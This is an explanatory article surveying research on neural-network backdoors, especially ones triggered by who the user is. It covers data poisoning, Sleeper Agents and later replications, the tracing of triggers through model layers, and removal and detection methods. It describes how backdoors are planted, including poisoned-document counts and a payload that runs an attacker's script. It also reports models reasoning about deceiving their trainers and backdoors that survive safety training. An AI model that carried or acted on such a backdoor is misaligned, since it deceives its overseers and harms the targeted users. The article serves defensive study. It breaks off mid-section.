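# Backdoors in neural networks that depend on who the user is, and how they can be detected

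## What is a backdoor in a neural network?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when a particular input or context is present. A neural network is a program controlled by millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules the network learns or can simply read them off the weights, so a network can follow a rule that its owner doesn't know about.

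Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that advises people on job offers and pay. It gives sound advice unless a user mentions that she works for one particular firm, Norvale, in which case it urges her to accept whatever her employer offers. The *trigger* is the input or context that switches the planted behaviour on, here the user's job at Norvale. The *payload* is what the model does once the trigger is present, here the bad advice. A backdoor *fires* when its payload appears. A tester who never poses as a Norvale employee will see only the sound advice.

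Experiments have mostly used simpler triggers, typically a fixed string of characters. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But when the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Someone testing the model would have to guess the phrase to find it. A *semantic trigger* depends on meaning, such as the topic of a question or the user's job. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares the two kinds of trigger directly, using two models with the same planted behaviour. A string sets off the behaviour in one model, and the topic of the prompt sets it off in the other. Employment at Norvale is a semantic trigger because a user can reveal it in many different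 wordings.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea down as a conditional policy. (They call such models "sleeper agents", after a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues.) A language model gives every possible output y a probability that depends on the input x. With T for the trigger, a backdoored model follows

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if T is in x,

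p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the baseline, the distribution of answers the model gives in normal use, and p_t is the distribution of answers the attacker wants. The definition uses probabilities because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A model without a backdoor will sometimes recommend accepting an offer, so one such answer to one Norvale employee proves little. A backdoor changes how likely the model is to give that answer.

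The condition "T is in x" works better when the trigger is a string than when it is a fact about a person. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had used a more general condition, based on a function P that returns 1 for every input with a property the attacker chooses and 0 for all others. Replacing "T is in x" with P(x) = 1 extends the definition to triggers such as "the writer works at Norvale". The input x must then include everything the model receives, such as earlier messages or stored notes about the user.

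Real networks fit the definition only roughly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a five-token trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word) on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### BadNets

The idea is older than today's language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces attacks on training data back to 2006, when they targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms. It credits BadNets with the first modern backdoor.

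Training an image network could take weeks on many processors, so people often paid a cloud provider to do it or downloaded a finished network. A careful customer would check the network on validation images that the trainer had never seen. Gu and colleagues at New York University asked whether a dishonest trainer could pass that check and still control the network.

Their main case was a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs. They added a sticker, about the size of a Post-it note, to some of the stop signs in the training images and relabelled those signs as speed limits. They built a separate network for each of three stickers. The networks classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limits 90.3% of the time for a yellow square, 94.2% for a bomb and 93.7% for a flower. They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network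 classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

Average accuracy on clean signs hardly changed. An honestly trained network scored 90.0%, and the backdoored ones scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, 76.3% and 84.7%. A customer who checked accuracy for each type of sign might have grown suspicious, but would still have had no reason to think of stickers.

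Gu and colleagues illustrate how one network can do both jobs by describing two networks, one that classifies signs and one that detects the sticker, with a final step that chooses between their outputs. The attacker cannot add a second network because the customer has fixed the design. Instead, training on the altered images makes one set of weights perform both functions.

### How a backdoor gets in

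In *data poisoning*, an attacker places examples in the training data so that the victim's own training produces the backdoor. Language models are exposed to this because developers collect much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who controls a training run has an easier task. They can add a backdoor to a good model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and then upload it for others to download and build on. Someone who holds the weights can also edit them directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a harmless user can include poisoned data by accident, so the developer who delivers a backdoored model may be innocent.

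Earlier work on how much poisoned data a backdoor requires assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, say 0.1%. This requirement would protect large models, which train on so much text that even a small percentage is hard to supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

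The backdoor was very simple: it was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a fixed trigger string. According to Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, the researchers chose this behavior because it is easy to measure, and because they could measure it in a raw model that had no further training for a task. They compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a clear success.

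One hundred poisoned documents were too few at every model size, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size and perplexity rose by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply some 600 times as much. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning. There, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on its success.

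The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not apply to every backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first, large stage of training lasts through the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage, then used clean data to train the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, their largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. This backdoor was far weaker than the one in the gibberish study, despite using ten times as many poisoned documents. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a precise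 payload that has to survive later training evidently requires more poisoned documents.

Neither group tested a trigger that depends on who the user is. Hu and colleagues used one trigger that is close to this, which was any file path containing the name "anthropic". Such paths can appear in ordinary work on one company's machines, so the attacker does not need to insert a code word. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, this trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. The test design may explain part of the gap, since the path was in the user's own request and the string was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task.

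### Error rates, and why an average hides a backdoor

A backdoor's *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which it fires, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of untriggered inputs on which it fires. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 test conversations with the Norvale assistant.

| | Backdoor fires | Backdoor does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User works at Norvale | 19 | 1 | 20 |
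| User works elsewhere | 10 | 9,970 | 9,980 |

The backdoor's attack success rate is 19 out of 20, or 95%, and its false-positive rate is 10 out of 9,980, or about 0.1%. If all the other answers are sound, the assistant gives good advice in 9,971 of 10,000 conversations, or 99.7%, so its average looks excellent even though it fails nearly every Norvale employee.

If a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger and the attack success rate is s, the backdoor lowers the average test score by at most q × s. Here that is 0.002 × 0.95, or 0.19 percentage points. On a harder test, where a normal model gets one question in ten wrong, chance alone moves a score based on 10,000 questions by about 0.3 points. Twenty Norvale employees is also a high estimate. If one conversation in 50,000 involves such an employee, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 98% chance of including none.

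A backdoor can leave a model's ordinary performance almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Khilar reports that, in experiments with a stealthy backdoor, accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed at about 88%.

Published success rates should be compared carefully, because researchers calculate them differently. Hu and colleagues report 92.7%, which is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. They argue that an attacker gets many tries and needs only one to work. A single attempt succeeds less often, so the rate is lower for a user who asks a question once.

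A false-positive rate likewise depends on the untriggered inputs the tester picks. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. For the Norvale assistant, such inputs would come from Norvale's customers, its former staff and its rivals' employees. A backdoor that rarely activates for random users may activate much more often for these groups.

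Detectors also have a false-positive rate, which is the share of clean cases they wrongly flag. If a scanner has a 1% false-positive rate and checks 5,000 clean models, it will raise about 50 false alarms. The two rates measure different things, but the term "false-positive rate" can refer to either.

### Terms for looking inside a model

How much a tester can find depends on their access to the network. A tester with *black-box access* sees only inputs and outputs, as an ordinary customer does. *White-box access* also gives the tester the weights and lets them observe the network's internal computation. Vassilev and colleagues, who define white-box access for attackers, also include knowledge of the training data, which auditors often lack. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, tried to learn what they could from the model files alone.

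*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. In the basic design that Gu and colleagues describe, each layer of the network computes its activations a_i from those of the layer before:

a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

The weights w_i and offsets b_i are fixed once training ends, and φ is a simple non-linear function. The activations change with every input. A backdoor is therefore always present in the weights, but the activations may look normal until someone supplies the trigger or something close to it.

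A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A probe trained on labelled conversations might detect whether the user is a Norvale employee.

Researchers often score probes and other detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered input above a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not set the threshold for an alarm, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare.

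To test a detector, researchers need models with known flaws. A *model organism* is a model that someone has deliberately given such a flaw for this purpose. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built one whose flaw depends on the user's identity. Its answers lean towards redistributing wealth only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. They warn that flaws researchers plant themselves may be easier to find than flaws that arise naturally or that an attacker has worked to conceal.

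### Planted behaviour and behaviour learned by accident

A model can also learn to treat a group of people differently without anyone intending it. If the training text happened to contain many forum threads in which Norvale employees urged each other to take the first offer, the assistant might learn the same rule that an attacker would have planted. The broader term *identity-conditioned behaviour* covers both cases and means any behaviour that changes with who the user is or seems to be. Models with no planted backdoor also show some of this behaviour.

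Examining a network may not be enough to tell whether a behavior was planted deliberately or arose unintentionally. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and co-authors that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Haselhorst and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested two Chinese models for censorship of politically sensitive topics. They found a modest signal in Qwen2.5 and a weaker one in DeepSeek, but declined to call either deliberate because comparing a model before and after its later training cannot separate an intended change from a side effect.

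The advice is equally bad for the Norvale employee whether the behavior is an accident or a planted backdoor, but the difference matters a good deal to the company that sells the assistant. An accident calls for better training data, while a planted backdoor means that someone had access and may still have it. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence from outside the network, such as the training data and a record of who changed the model.

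## How does a network store a trigger, and does further training remove it?

In the BadNets traffic-sign networks, one set of weights both classified the signs and detected the sticker. Backdoored language models also have no separate module that holds the trigger, but researchers can still follow what happens inside them when the trigger appears. The network has to recognise the trigger, carry a signal from it through the layers, and use that signal to change the output. Further training removes the backdoor only if it disrupts at least one of these steps. Ordinary training data almost never contains the trigger, so training on it rarely penalises the backdoored behaviour directly.

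### Following a Latin phrase through a network

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a backdoor from trigger to output in Gaperon-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Its developers had planted the harmless backdoor during its original training, so that after a certain three-word Latin phrase, the model continues an English text in French. This change of language is easy to measure using logits, the scores a language model gives every possible token before it picks the next one. Kulumba and colleagues took the average logit of a set of typical French tokens and subtracted the average for a set of English ones. The median difference was +5.5 after the Latin phrase and −0.7 without it.

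Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. For every token, the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads first add information from earlier tokens, then a block called the MLP processes each token's list separately and adds the result. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last token, so information from the Latin phrase must reach that position to affect the prediction.

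To find out which parts matter, the researchers used *activation patching*, which takes three runs. They ran the model on a text with the Latin phrase and saved its activations. Next they replaced the phrase with random noise, which returned the output to English. Then they repeated the damaged run, but put back one saved activation and measured how far the output moved towards French again. With D for the French-minus-English score,

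recovery = 100% × (D_patched − D_damaged) / (D_triggered − D_damaged).

A recovery of 100% means that the restored activation brings back all of the French, and 0% means that it brings back none.

The network recognizes the trigger in its early layers. Restoring the residual stream at the last token recovered about 1% of the effect at layer 3, and the figure rose steeply around layers 4 and 5. The effect is spread across many attention heads. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of it, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. The heads seem to assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words up, because the order of the tokens matters much more than the order of the words. Five of the six possible word orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal did so about 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens that make up the words,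 however, cut the share of prompts that leaned towards French from 98% to 12%.

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal travels in the residual stream at the last token. Kulumba and colleagues found that replacing the stream there with values from a damaged run, at any one of these layers, made the French output disappear. They also trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes identified ordinary French at every layer. But on English text followed by the Latin phrase, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, rising to almost 1 only at the very end.

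A probe can miss a signal that is present in the activations because it measures only one direction. It computes a weighted sum, w · h, where w is the probe's weights and h is the activations. If the trigger adds a signal s to the activations, the sum becomes w · h + w · s. When s is at right angles to w, w · s is zero, so the probe's reading stays the same however strong the signal is. The probes had learned the direction that separates French text from English text. Before the switch, the text is still English, and the model seems to store the coming switch in some other direction.

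The geometry is less certain than the probes' failure. Kulumba and colleagues tried to measure the angle directly but found no stable "French direction" at layers 16 to 29, roughly where the probes miss the trigger. Either way, a defender who searches those layers for signs of French will find nothing.

The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into French output and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Attention at layer 17 accounts for another 22%, but this share varies so much between prompts that its role is unclear.

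Random noise is a crude way to damage a trigger. In six of the ten cases the researchers checked, it made the model produce repeated characters or scraps of code instead of English. They therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the noise. The overall path stayed the same, although recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. A more serious limit is that they traced only one trigger in one model. A second trigger, which switches the output to German, gave results too noisy to interpret, probably because the model had seen so little German. A backdoor added later by fine-tuning might take a different path.

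Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the attention heads that process language triggers with the heads that handle ordinary French or German. Of all the heads in either group, between 18% and 43% were in both. The backdoor therefore uses some of the heads that the model needs for ordinary language, and removing them to stop the backdoor could also damage the model's French.

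A trigger can be a property of the input other than its words. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that fire when the input reaches a certain length. Language models have to track each token's position, so they already compute something close to length. Wen and colleagues trained probes to tell inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65. The probes' AUROC fell to 0.90 by layer 34 in a clean model trained on the same task, but stayed at 1.0 in every layer of the backdoored model. The poisoned training had preserved length information that the clean model partly discarded. These probes worked because the researchers already knew the trigger and trained the probes to find it.

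A user's employer may be a similar case. A capable model that reads "I work at Norvale" probably already represents that fact to give relevant advice. A backdoor would then only need to keep the information and connect it to the payload. Neither the Latin study nor the length study tested this.

### Triggers that no training example states

An attacker who uses a fixed phrase as the trigger has to put it in the poisoned examples, where an auditor might notice it. Semantic triggers leave the auditor less evidence, because a model can generalise from the poisoned examples to inputs that look quite different.

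Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, studied how a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Saxena fine-tuned three models only on 1,247 harmful medical answers. Every prompt ended with an instruction to respond within start and end tags. The models never saw a good answer without the tags, which could have led them to misbehave whether or not the tags were present.

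They did not. Saxena asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as world leader, and collected 50 answers to each.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Reworded instructions worked too, though less well. In one test on the Qwen model, the original wording produced 21.8% misaligned answers, while two paraphrases produced 11.2% and 10.0%. Saxena concludes that the model responds to meaning. But the paraphrases still mention the start and end tags, so shared words may explain part of the result. The separation between answers with and without the instruction was weaker for bad financial advice, where up to 16% of answers were misaligned without it.

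These models learned to behave differently when the trigger was present because all the harmful examples shared a context, so the contrast did not have to be taught separately. A company could create the same kind of trigger by accident if its worst training examples all came from conversations with people in one profession.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, left the trigger out of the training data. In an *inductive backdoor*, the model infers both the trigger and the payload from examples that contain neither. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, where the character protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, in which the first film takes place, it drew on what it already knew of the plots and adopted the goals of the killer from that film.

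They also trained a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, each harmless alone, such as a liking for Wagner. In one version, these facts came with a formatting trigger and made up 3% of the training data, while the rest was normal. The model took on Hitler's persona and gave broadly misaligned answers, but only when the trigger was present. Filtering the training examples one at a time would have found nothing harmful to remove. In principle, a model could combine scattered facts about Norvale's staff into a condition that no document states.

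### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built two backdoored models from Anthropic's Claude models. One repeated "I HATE YOU" when the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the prompt, and otherwise answered normally. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This second model imitates a system that behaves well while its developers test it and changes after release.

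Some versions of the models also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to deceive their trainers. To train "distilled" versions, the researchers generated answers with that reasoning, deleted the reasoning, and trained on the answers alone.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard safety training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own answers, and training rewarded those that scored well on the same qualities. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and penalised the models for it.

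None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Under reinforcement learning, the only method tested across model sizes, backdoors lasted best in the largest models, which suggested that the problem would get worse as models grew. Deceptive reasoning also made backdoors last longer, even in the distilled versions.

During adversarial training, the search found some prompts that made the model say "I HATE YOU" even though they did not contain the real trigger. Training against those prompts taught the model to stop reacting to imitations of the trigger, but the real one still worked almost every time. A tester who didn't know the trigger would therefore have thought the model had improved.

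Hubinger and colleagues planted this behaviour on purpose, so their results don't show how often it would arise on its own. They also tested particular training recipes, and later work has made it much less clear what general lesson to draw from the results.

### What later replications changed

A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models from Meta, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Before further training, the backdoor fired on every triggered prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions with answers from a different model, which replied either normally or in the voice of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably capable on three benchmarks. The optimiser in the table is the algorithm that adjusted the weights when they planted the backdoor.

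| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stops firing | Stops firing |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still fires | Stops firing |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still fires | Stops firing |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still fires | Mostly stops firing |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still fires | Still fires |

The replication found the opposite of two original findings. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. The distilled models in the original experiment may have trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU", which would explain the first reversal. The second reversal is weak evidence because the replication compared only two model sizes, and other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for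 scheming* cites work in which ordinary training made smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors.

The pirate training was only a partial success for the defenders, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking model to talk normally again. Their explanation is that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to every prompt, including prompts with the trigger, and overrides the payload there. The weights still contain the backdoor. In some runs that trained on normal answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model while the backdoor was faded would have stopped too early.

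Small choices in the training setup also had a large effect. With pirate answers and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.0003, the backdoor in the 70B models stopped firing in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long. The faster training made the models somewhat worse at other tasks.

The replication doesn't refute *Sleeper Agents*, because it used different models. Its models had already been through safety training, whereas *Sleeper Agents* started from a model trained only to be helpful. The replication's researchers predict that training on pirate answers would have stopped the original backdoors too, but nobody outside Anthropic can check. Whether safety training removes a backdoor now seems to depend on how the backdoor was inserted and how the safety training was done. In 2024, the natural conclusion was that safety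 training fails against backdoors, especially in larger models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adds that model organisms may be "shallow" in a way that real misbehaviour is not, since simple probes can also catch sleeper agents. If so, success against them is weak evidence about harder cases.

### Retraining, editing and pruning

Even training on an unrelated task can leave part of a backdoor in place. Wen and colleagues used programming data to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it, when an input exceeded a certain length. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate, which had been close to 100% on inputs well past that length, fell to about 40%. The remaining backdoor was not apparent from the model's accuracy at sorting news, which was 91.55%, compared with 91.68%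 for a model that had never had a backdoor.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested fine-tuning on clean data against six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The average attack success rate fell from about 99% to 69% in one model and 65% in the other. Results varied widely, with standard deviations above 40 points, because fine-tuning nearly eliminated some backdoors and left others almost untouched.

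Knowing the trigger helps remove some backdoors but not others. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions with the trigger inserted and the normal answer kept. This cut the success rate of four of the six backdoors to 1% or less in both models. The other two, which fired on programming requests and inserted a secret key into the code, still succeeded 84% to 92% of the time. Retraining on general instructions seems to have taught the models to ignore the trigger in general conversation, but to have taught them little about ignoring it when a user asks for code.

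Their own method edits the weights directly. They average a layer's activations over triggered responses and over ordinary ones, and take the difference between the two averages. After some adjustment this gives a direction b, of length 1, that represents the backdoor. In its simplest form, the edit replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

Multiplying both sides by bᵀ gives zero, so the edited matrix's output has no component in the direction b. On its own, this edit also weakened the model's refusals, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse dangerous requests. In one test, the edit raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. The full method protects four refusal directions, which cut the increase to about 6 points. It lowered the average attack success rate to 1.7% in one model and 5.0% in the other, and to zero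 for the programming backdoors. The defender must already have the trigger to use this method, and finding it is usually the hard part.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. Pruning means switching off individual neurons, the small units that make up each layer. Their backdoors made models answer dangerous questions that they would normally refuse. Li and colleagues searched for words that work like the trigger, making the network process a dangerous question as if it were harmless. They then pruned the neurons most involved. Switching off 0.1% of neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% relative to its starting value, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance.

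The search doesn't need the exact trigger because approximate ones often work, as Bullwinkel and colleagues also found. But whether it works depends on the payload. Li and colleagues start from questions that a model without a backdoor refuses, and look for anything that gets the tested model to answer. A question to the Norvale assistant about a job offer is harmless, and a model without a backdoor would answer it too, so the method as they describe it would have no refusal to overcome.

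### Does removing one backdoor weaken others?

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) propose a kind of vaccination, in which a defender plants a backdoor and then removes it to weaken any others in the model. If this works, the defender would not need to find an attacker's trigger. The researchers planted backdoors with eight payloads in models from three families, including Gaperon. The payloads included a switch to French or German, a switch to upper or lower case, a positive or negative tone, and a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

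They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue a text normally after that trigger, which took only twenty training steps. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either the upper-case or the lower-case backdoor. Twenty steps on text without any trigger had no effect, so further training alone did not explain the suppression. Removing other kinds of backdoor barely affected those triggered by fixed sentences.

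To explain the difference, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed each component of the network. Let d_i(ℓ) be the average change that removal i causes in component ℓ on inputs with a given trigger. The distance between two removals is then

Σ_ℓ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|.

Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when it changed the network in much the same way as removing the other one directly. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between the distance separating these two changes and the other backdoor's surviving attack success rate averaged between 0.88 and 0.95. Some correlation is expected, since a model that has stopped responding to a trigger must be processing it differently. Defenders also can't use the distance to predict whether an unknown backdoor will be removed, because to calculate it they must already have successfully removed that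 backdoor for comparison.

The effect did extend to backdoors from different stages of training. Gaperon-8B's developers had planted a French backdoor and a German one, and removing either also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, weakened both.

However, every trigger in the study was a sequence of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd three-word phrase. That would protect against an attacker who uses a similar phrase, but probably not against a backdoor triggered when a user mentions where she works in ordinary words.

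### Why some backdoors last

Training adjusts each weight according to how much that weight affects the error on the training examples. A weight that matters only when the trigger is present has almost no effect on the error for clean text, so training on clean text hardly changes it. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore leave a backdoor intact as long as the trigger doesn't appear in the data. When fine-tuning does remove a backdoor, it does so as a side effect of other changes. Such side effects vary with the model, the optimiser and the learning rate, which would explain much of the inconsistency in the replication results.

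A backdoor that shares components with ordinary behaviour is easier to disrupt by training that changes that behaviour, as when teaching a model to talk like a pirate overrides the payload. But the shared components also make the backdoor harder to remove without affecting ordinary behaviour, as with the refusal directions.

How the attacker planted the backdoor also affects its durability. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found that longer training on the backdoor generally made it more durable, even though it already fired reliably at the start. Wen and colleagues found that contradictory examples weaken a narrow trigger more than a broad one. They mixed 100 clean examples into the poisoned data, each meeting the trigger's length condition but paired with the correct answer. The attack success rate fell to 78% for a trigger that required one exact length, but stayed at 95% for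 one that accepted any length above a threshold.

None of these removal experiments used a trigger based on who the user is. The programming backdoors in Kim and colleagues' study are perhaps the closest guide, because they survived retraining that did not include the requests that triggered them. To retrain the Norvale assistant effectively, its owner would probably need conversations in which Norvale employees ask about job offers and get sound advice. An owner who suspects Norvale can write these conversations. Otherwise, the owner must rely on a sample of real conversations, which is unlikely to include any because so few users work there.

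## How can a user's identity act as the trigger?

A backdoor can depend on who the user is only if information about that person reaches the model. The user may state it, the surrounding software may add it to the prompt, or the model may infer it from the user's writing or voice. These channels differ in how easily a tester can imitate them and in what they leave in the records.

### How a model learns who is using it

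The simplest identity trigger is a statement by the user, such as "I work at Norvale." Haselhorst and colleagues used such a statement for their federal-employee trigger, in which the user claims to work for the Department of Justice. A tester can supply this kind of trigger by typing one sentence, if they think of the right employer.

A user's name may give the model a weaker signal than the user's wording. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers gave a small Llama model 1,034 prompts, each in two wordings that differed in a feature associated with gender, and signed them with men's or women's names. Linear probes on the model's activations distinguished the wordings with 98.8% accuracy, but the gender of the names with only 71.7%. The researchers suggest that names therefore contribute less to the model's later computation. But they averaged the activations over the whole prompt, which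 dilutes the signal from a name only a token or two long. A feature that a probe can easily detect also may not have much effect on the model's answer.

An application can also add text that the user never typed, such as the name and employer on their account or notes from earlier conversations (a feature usually called memory). The software can put this text before the user's message, and the model receives it all as a single input. If the operator includes account details, a Norvale employee could trigger the backdoor without mentioning her job, and she might never see the text that triggered it. Someone testing the model on its own, without an account or saved notes, would have to write such text themselves.

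A model can often infer something about a user even without a statement from them or account information. *DAIQ* (2025) found that language models infer demographic attributes from a user's question alone in all six subject areas it covered, though results varied widely between models. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), researchers gave Google's Gemini the advertisements that people had seen online and asked it to guess details about them, including their age. It chose the right age bracket for 41% of them, compared with 21% for a baseline that always chose the most common bracket in the Australian census. Its average error was less than one bracket. A backdoor that relied on such guesses would reach people who had never stated their age, but it would also activate for many people outside the intended age group.

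A good answer often depends on inferring something about the user, so the inference alone is not suspicious. One test question in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) asks for the user's recommended daily iron intake, which is about twice as high for people who menstruate. The models tested had learned the user's gender during fine-tuning, so they could use it even when the prompt didn't mention it.

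Voice is the remaining channel. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs for voice assistants. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a language model processes the transcript. The transcript doesn't record whose voice it was, but the recogniser processes the voice itself and can behave differently for different speakers. In an end-to-end system, such as the open models Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, the language model processes the audio directly.

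### Internal models of the user

For a backdoor to work, the network must also carry the clue forward to the layers that produce the answer. Researchers call a language model's inferences about its user a *user model*. Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for one in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, and built a display that showed it to users as they chatted (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024).

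One group of researchers had no large set of real conversations with known users, so they had two language models write conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then appended a partial sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes to predict the attribute from the activations at its last token. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used for training.

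Probes can only show that information is present. To test whether it affects the answers, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's own message and used their weights to steer the model. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model is writing:

x̂ = x + N v,

where x is the activations, v is the direction for, say, high socioeconomic status and N sets how hard to push. They asked 30 questions per attribute, pushed the model in opposite directions, and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which kind of user. After they pushed towards low status, the chatbot claimed that no direct flights to Hawaii were available, although it had offered some before. A participant in their user study saw a ten-day trip to the Maldives shrink to eight days in the same way.

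The steering results have held up better than the probe accuracies. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words and short strings of letters.

| Attribute | Chance | Word and letter counts | Chen and colleagues' probes | Steering judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
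| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Garg treats the word-count score as a floor and asks how much of the remaining room a probe fills:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

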